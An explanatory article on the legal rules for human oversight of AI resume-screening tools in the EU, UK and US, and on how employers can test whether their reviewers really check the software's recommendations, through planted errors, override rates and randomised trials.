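Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article singles out systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, which include resume screening tools.

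The AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is weaker than it sounds. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, but the warning that Kupfer and colleagues tested led participants to open more pages without choosing better applicants. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. Even when a regulator can confirm that a warning exists, it cannot check whether a recruiter had the warning in mind when rejecting an applicant.

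Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Lawmakers did not require a similar check before an employer rejects an applicant.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that the system is being used to screen them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

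The word "support" may matter most for viewing time. A recruiter who has to clear 3,000 applications in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each, however well she is trained. One could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support. But the Act does not define the term, and Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The Act also does not require the logs to show how long anyone looked at an application.

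### The delay to December 2027

Employers do not have to meet these requirements until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated, confirms the new date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of these standards had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so employers still have no finished standard for how much oversight is enough.

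If a system is already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a tool it bought in 2026 without meeting Article 26, as long as the vendor does not significantly change its design.

The amendment also softened employers' existing duty to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. Employers now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, a duty that is easier to meet with a short training course.

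### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

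Article 22 allows an employer to automate a decision only if this is necessary for entering into a contract, the law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. The applicant can usually still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

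Most employers would rather argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision. The 2018 guidelines limit this argument by requiring more than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as having made the decision.

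The Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

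The Court was partly trying to close a gap in applicants' access to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to explain.

In recruitment, the closest parallel is a job platform that scores applicants for its own purposes and passes the scores to employers. If employers nearly always reject people with low scores, the platform may be making automated decisions even though a recruiter issues each rejection. The parallel is weaker when an employer runs the software on its own applicants, because the employer is then usually responsible for both the score and the rejection. That leaves no similar gap to close, and the question is again whether the review was a token gesture.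 The Court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Since February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has treated a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person gave it a token review. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Resume scoring is a form of profiling, so a recruiter who relies mainly on a suitability score may struggle to show meaningful involvement.

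Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than under the EU rule. UK employers can now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, provided they tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer who wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved may therefore break the law by not offering these safeguards, even though it could have legally automated the decision in full. Restrictions remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership, which resumes sometimes contain.

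The Act does not define "meaningful", though it allows ministers to do so in regulations. The ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection, which it first wrote under the older law, says reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account. They also need real authority to go against the recommendation. The guidance warns about automation bias by name. It sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer can hardly consider all the data in a two-page resume within a few seconds.

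### New York City, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement. The law does not apply if a recruiter treats the score as one criterion and gives work experience at least as much weight.

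Covered employers do not have to provide human review, but they must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Employers therefore have an incentive to describe their software as a minor factor, and outsiders can seldom check whether that description is accurate. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators examine 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

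California's privacy regulations come closest to describing what a reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it by producing an output that the business uses without human involvement. Human involvement requires someone who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
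- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If any of these is missing, the tool counts as automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using such tools for hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must notify applicants before using the tool, explain on request how it reached its result, and in some cases let people opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

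A separate set of California rules, in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems that make a decision or help a person make one. Human review careful enough to exempt an employer from the privacy duties would therefore not exempt it from these rules.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's broader AI Act before that act had taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. Hiring is one of these decisions, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. According to the National Law Review, a tool materially influences a decision if it plays a meaningful role, which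 it could still do when a recruiter signs off on the decision.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the old law would have imposed, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It gives people a right to human review and reconsideration after some adverse decisions, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The most important review may therefore happen after a rejection, when the applicant asks for it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must write detailed rules before it takes effect.

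### Mobley v. Workday

Federal discrimination law sets no standard for human involvement in hiring decisions. A hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court has applied this principle to managers' subjective judgements since 1988, so having a recruiter review the software's output does not exempt an employer. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

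Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to manage applications. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. One rejection, he says, arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In her view, the complaint described software that took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying criteria that employers had set.

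In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had objected that employers use its tools in different ways, but the judge gave more weight at that stage to whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants, a question they shared. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated. How employers reviewed its recommendations could still matter later, because Workday could try to show that recruiters, not its software, caused the rejections.

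### Eight seconds per candidate and 98 percent agreement

Suppose a recruiter screens 1,000 applications for a payroll job. The software marks each one with a tick or a cross. She has the authority to override it, spends eight seconds on each application, and follows 980 of the recommendations.

Neither figure proves that she let the software decide. Eight seconds is slightly longer than the average Ladders reported for an initial screen, in which recruiters apparently had no software recommendations. If the job requires a payroll qualification that most applicants lack, a careful recruiter could confirm most of the crosses in eight seconds each and rarely disagree.

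For less clear-cut candidates, 98 percent agreement is suspiciously high. In Dell'Acqua's study, unaided recruiters and the good software would have agreed on only about 65 percent of applications if their mistakes were unrelated. Related mistakes would raise that figure, but probably not to 98 percent unless the recommendations influenced the recruiter or the cases were easy.

The overall override rate also may not show who received a real review. Suppose the software gave 50 applicants a tick and 950 a cross, and the recruiter's only overrides were to reject 20 applicants with a tick. She overruled 40 percent of the ticks, which looks like independent judgement, but none of the crosses. Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals, so her review could be meaningful for an applicant with a tick and a formality for one with a cross.

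The table applies each rule to her work, assuming the cases were not all easy. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court has ruled on these facts.

| Rule | Does her review count? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It may be a token gesture, especially for applicants with a cross | How much influence is enough, and when an employer "draws strongly" on a score |
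| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | It may not be meaningful, because the decision rests largely on profiling | What "meaningful" requires in minutes or overrides |
| California privacy regulations | Probably not, unless she can analyse the other relevant information in eight seconds | How thorough the analysis has to be |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The law probably applies, because the software seems to outweigh every other criterion | How to measure the weight of a recommendation |
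| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The law probably applies, because the tool plays a meaningful role | Details that the attorney general's rules may supply |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The tool is high-risk whatever she does, but she may lack the necessary support | Any minimum time, workload or override rate |
| US discrimination law | Her review gives no exemption | Whether the software or the recruiter caused a disparity |

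An employer could improve its position under California's test by showing what the reviewer looked at. If the qualification is on the first line of each resume and she checked it every time, eight seconds may be long enough to read everything relevant to a clear rejection. But if the software rejected people for "limited leadership potential", she could not have checked that in the same time. The written instructions she was given would matter too. A target of 450 applications an hour, or one every eight seconds, would weaken an employer's claim that it expected independent judgement.

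### Should human review reduce an employer's duties?

Employers can reasonably argue that the law should treat software that informs a recruiter differently from software that rejects people by itself. The first is less dangerous if the recruiter really decides, and a rule that treats the two alike gives employers little legal reason to pay for careful review. At $40 an hour, the average rate in Dell'Acqua's experiment, reading 10,000 applications would cost about $3,400 at 31 seconds each and about $900 at eight seconds each. California's regulations give employers some benefit in return for the extra $2,500.

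The same arithmetic also supports the opposite view, because if a regulator cannot easily tell careful review from quick approval, most employers will pay $900 for quick approval and claim the benefit of careful review. The ICO found that many employers mistakenly believed that people were making their decisions, which suggests that some would make this claim in good faith. Reviewers also tend to follow biased recommendations, so a law that drops other safeguards when a person is present may remove them where applicants need them most.

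Some critics would therefore shift the burden from the reviewer to the organisation. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) concerns public bodies. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises his alternative as institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate the system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. A private employer has no electorate to approve its software, but it could still be required to show that the software works and that adding a reviewer improves the result.

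Whether human review relaxes a legal duty should probably depend on the duty. If a person has already considered an application properly, it makes sense to relax the applicant's right to demand human intervention, since the applicant has received most of what that right is meant to secure. There is much less reason to relax the duty to test software for discrimination, because bias may show up only when someone compares many shortlists, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. A recruiter can't do that from a single application, however long she reads it.

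## How can an employer tell whether its human review works?

An employer can attach wrong recommendations to fictitious applications and count how many its reviewers catch. It can also compare reviewers' decisions on real applications with and without recommendations. Viewing times and override rates are easier to collect, but they can be the same whether review is good or bad. Recruiters' own accounts are not a reliable substitute for testing, because some recruiters who feel in control rarely check the software's output.

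### What recruiters say about their own control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. They found 19 participants by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. In interviews lasting about an hour, they asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire to reduce memory errors.

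The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 percent of applicants whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent followed her instructions. Another used an AI filter for initial screening and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. She would probably never find out if the filter removed a good applicant, so she had little opportunity to lose confidence in it.

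Recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, so it influenced decisions before anyone saw a recommendation. A director of recruitment said that his team had used an AI-written rubric without noticing that one item should not have been there. Reviewers can apply a flawed rubric correctly, so an employer that tests only how they respond to AI recommendations would miss this problem.

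Surati and colleagues used the same interviews to infer how much control the recruiters actually had, without watching them work or examining logs. They also selected people who used generative AI, so the study does not show how common these habits are. But contradictions within one person's account are a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire.

Other recruiters depart from AI recommendations, though not always for good reasons. For *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 US recruiters in 2020 and 2021 about sourcing, or finding people to invite to apply. Many used their knowledge of an employer to overrule the software. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if his LinkedIn profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. Others judged "maturity" from profile photos or estimated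 age from graduation years. Six kept strictly to the listed requirements, some because they knew little about the firm they were recruiting for.

Employers adopt the tools to make searches more consistent, but recruiters then add their own inconsistent judgements, which Fernandez Cruz calls a "paradox of fairness". These recruiters clearly influenced who got a chance. That would count in their favour in a test of whether a person made the decision, but the test would not show whether they decided better than the software. Their accounts are also self-reported and may leave out times when they accepted a recommendation without thinking.

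### Viewing time

Viewing time is most useful for showing that a review did not happen. If nobody opened an application, or someone opened it for one second, nobody read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, even after the employer corrects the log for idle pages and other distortions.

An employer should start by counting the applications that reviewers barely looked at, separately for each type of recommendation. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, the ICO reports that it often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager knew from training that he should review everyone, but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them.

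Even without a log, an employer can compare the time reviewers have with the time they need. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software testing, recommends tracking this along with the length of the queue. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company receiving about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading every application once, at the median of 31 seconds in Lerner and Bergman's study, would take about 86 hours. Two recruiters working 40 hours each could not finish in a week, even if they did nothing else.

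### Override rate

A low override rate can mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. In an invented example, two employers each screen 1,000 applications, and their reviewers override 1 percent of the recommendations.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's accuracy | 99% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 8 | 8 |
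| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes after review | 4 | 194 |

The reviewer at employer A caught 80 percent of the software's mistakes, and the reviewer at employer B caught 4 percent. An employer can't tell which kind of reviewer it has unless it knows how often its software is wrong about its own applicants.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. The rule is sensible if there are enough decisions. If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 recommendations contain no mistakes, so a reviewer who overrides none of them may have done nothing wrong. The rule is also easier to apply to software, where a tester can often confirm a fault by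 running the program, than to hiring, where an employer has no equivalent way to confirm that it should have interviewed someone.

A high override rate can also be misleading. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because frequent corrections are not necessarily good ones. A recruiter who overrides the AI to reject people because of their photos looks as independent in a log as one who overrides it after noticing missing qualifications.

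Written reasons help to separate the two. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, suggests logging each override and what the reviewer considered when making the final decision. But a recruiter who thinks an applicant is too old will probably write "not a good fit", so someone else has to read a sample of the applications too. Requiring reasons only for overrides is also a mistake, because it makes agreement the easier choice. An employer could ask for a sentence on a random sample of accepted recommendations as well.

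### Planted errors

Suppose an employer writes 50 fictitious applications for payroll jobs and gives each a wrong recommendation, either a tick for an applicant who lacks a required qualification or a cross for a strong one. The employer then mixes them with real applications. If reviewers override 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, the detection rate is 40 percent.

With only 50 errors, the measured catch rate is imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The Wilson score method (unrelated to Wilson and colleagues), which works well for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 percent for the catch rate. The employer can be fairly confident that its reviewers would miss at least 46 percent of similar errors, but it can't rule out that they would catch slightly more than half.

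The interval assumes that the 50 results are independent. If five reviewers saw ten errors each, two might have caught all of theirs and the other three none. The overall detection rate would still be 40 percent, but no reviewer would have a rate close to that. The sample would effectively be five reviewers, and the interval for similar recruiters would widen to about 12 to 77 percent. The employer should therefore check how much the results vary between reviewers before relying on the overall rate.

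The result also depends on which errors the employer plants. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), success at finding errors depends partly on how detectable they are. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors involved missing qualifications, and reviewers caught 18 of them. The other 25 involved good applicants who described their experience in unusual words, and reviewers caught only 2. If the software's real mistakes are mostly of the second kind, the detection rate in practice may be closer to 8 percent than to the test's overall rate of 40 percent.

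A detection rate by itself also doesn't measure reliance. Some of the 50 applications may be hard to judge with or without software, so similar reviewers should judge the same applications without recommendations. If these reviewers get 22 right, the wrong recommendations probably made little difference, but if they get 40 right, the wrong recommendations halved the number of correct decisions.

The test also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the employer adds 200 fictitious applications with correct recommendations. If reviewers override 80 of these, or 40 percent, they reject correct recommendations as often as wrong ones and cannot tell them apart. If they override only 4, or 2 percent, they are much better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

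How good reviewers need to be depends on how accurate the software is. If it is right 90 percent of the time, reviewers who catch 40 percent of its mistakes reduce the total number of mistakes only if they override fewer than about 4.4 percent of its correct recommendations. If they override 4 of 200 correct recommendations in a test, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent, so even this fairly large test would not quite settle whether they reduce mistakes.

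The test applications must be fictitious, because a reviewer who misses a wrong cross on a real application rejects a real person. Fictitious applicants can still harm real ones by taking places on a shortlist, so the employer should remove them and fill the gaps before inviting anyone. Reviewers should know that the employer sometimes runs such tests, but not which applications are fictitious. The planted errors should be rare, perhaps 50 in several thousand applications, because reviewers who keep finding obvious mistakes will become unusually suspicious.

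Some regulators and researchers already suggest similar methods. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for auditors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using cases known to be wrong in training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats planted faults partly as a way to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. If that works, reviewers will be more careful while the tests continue, so the results will overstate how well they check once the tests stop.

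### Trials that withhold recommendations

An employer can measure how much reviewers rely on the software by running it on all real applications but hiding its recommendations for a random sample of them. The system records the hidden recommendations so that the employer can compare them with the reviewers' decisions. Reliance is how much more often reviewers agree with recommendations they see than with hidden ones.

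That difference does not show whether the recommendations improved decisions. To find out, the employer could compare how many shortlisted applicants from each group pass an interview, using interviewers who do not know whether the reviewer saw a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses similar blinding, so that recommendations can affect the outcome only through the person's decision. Its framework also lets researchers compare decisions made by people alone, people with AI, and AI alone.

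An employer that interviews only shortlisted applicants learns nothing about the good applicants whom reviewers rejected, so it could also interview a small random sample of rejected applicants from both groups. It should also compare viewing times and the share of each demographic group that reviewers advance, since a trial might show a difference in fairness even if it shows none in interview results.

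The simplest design randomly selects which applications a recruiter sees with a recommendation. But seeing those recommendations may change how she judges the other applications. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this design can give a biased estimate of what would happen if she always had recommendations. Its review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

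One proposal is to measure several effects separately. The figures here are invented and show how many fictitious applications four groups of recruiters judge correctly in the eighth week of a trial.

| Recruiters' access to recommendations | Correct decisions in week 8 |
|---|---|
| Never | 72% |
| For the first time in week 8 | 78% |
| Since week 1 | 74% |
| In weeks 1 to 7, but not in week 8 | 69% |

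Seeing recommendations immediately improves recruiters' performance by 6 points (78 − 72), which is all a one-day trial would have found. Recruiters who have used them since the start do 4 points worse than those who have just received them, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The overall benefit after eight weeks is therefore 2 points (6 − 4). Recruiters who lose the recommendations do 3 points worse than those who never had them, which suggests that they lost some skill while using them.

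These figures would not explain why the benefit shrank. Recruiters might have started accepting wrong recommendations, or become annoyed with the software and ignored correct ones. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out. An employer also has some reason to measure lost skill, since one junior recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study worried about being unable to do her job without ChatGPT.

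Wang and Baiocchi estimate all these effects by assigning some people to have recommendations throughout, some never to have them, and others to start or stop at different times. Over eight weekly periods, an employer would need at least 16 recruiters to have one in each pattern, and far more for precise results. An employer with fewer recruiters could randomly assign each one to have recommendations always or never. This estimates the overall effect more efficiently but cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation.

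Any such trial needs to protect real applicants. The employer should only show or hide the software's recommendations, not alter them. It should also treat applicants for the same job alike, which it can do by randomly assigning whole vacancies to recruiters. Before any rejection is sent, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the recommendation could reread every application on which the first reviewer and the software disagreed. The trial would use the first reviewer's decision, but the applicant would still benefit from the second reading. The employer should also decide in advance what difference between groups of applicants would lead it to stop the trial.

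### Workload, monitoring and time targets

Reviewers who miss most planted errors may have too many applications to review. An employer could check this by repeating the test at different workloads, for example by randomly assigning reviewers 100 applications on some days and 400 on others. If they catch far more errors on the days with fewer applications, hiring another reviewer would probably help more than retraining the existing ones.

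Small tests are also a poor basis for judging individual reviewers, because chance alone can produce large differences in their scores. If every reviewer had a 40 percent chance of catching each planted error and each saw ten, about one in six would catch two or fewer, and another one in six would catch six or more.

Closer monitoring can also change what reviewers do. Reviewers who believe the employer wants more overrides can produce them by rejecting a few recommended applicants at random. Eye tracking would give better data than a page timer, but permanent eye tracking is intrusive, and reviewers may reasonably object to it. Short tests with volunteers, with results reported for the whole team, would be less intrusive.

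*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that when an employer measures how many cases reviewers process, overriding the software should not hurt their careers. Suppose a recruiter has four hours for 400 applications, or 36 seconds each, and must spend a minute explaining each override. Each explanation takes longer than she has to review another application, so she has a good reason to agree with the software even if nobody has told her to.

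A viewing-time target can make the records less reliable without improving the review. If the employer tells the same recruiter to spend at least 45 seconds on each application, she needs five hours but has only four. She can meet the target by opening several applications in separate tabs and letting their timers run together. The log will then show five hours of viewing in a four-hour shift, so the employer can detect the overlap.

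### Audits that include the reviewer

No employer or regulator appears to have published an audit showing how many wrong recommendations recruiters catch. New York City's mandatory bias audits examine how a tool affects demographic groups but do not require a test of the recruiter. The ICO's 2024 audit of AI in recruitment focused on the companies that develop the tools.

The ICO's 2026 findings come closest, because the regulator looked at what hiring managers did with the scores. Employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO distinguishes this from an audit or investigation. The regulator studied processes rather than outcomes, so it could identify managers who were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates but not how many good candidates they wrongly rejected. A few employers regularly checked their outcomes for bias, which is useful but does not separate the human reviewer's influence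 from the software's.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses two ways auditors could assess human oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that a reviewer has had training and knows about automation bias. An auditor running an empirical test would watch whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap, but a reviewer could satisfy every item and still miss most mistakes. The test requires people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

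Employers also have no agreed standard for identifying some of the most important hiring errors. An auditor can plant a resume that lacks a payroll qualification and know that a tick beside that qualification is wrong, but people disagree about what makes a shortlist unfair. To test for unfairness, the auditor would have to choose a measure of it in advance and compare many decisions.

An employer can audit a sample of decisions to find out how well its reviewers work, but the audit cannot replace the review itself. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the ICO, in its draft guidance, expects a person to assess every decision and does not accept occasional spot checks as human involvement.
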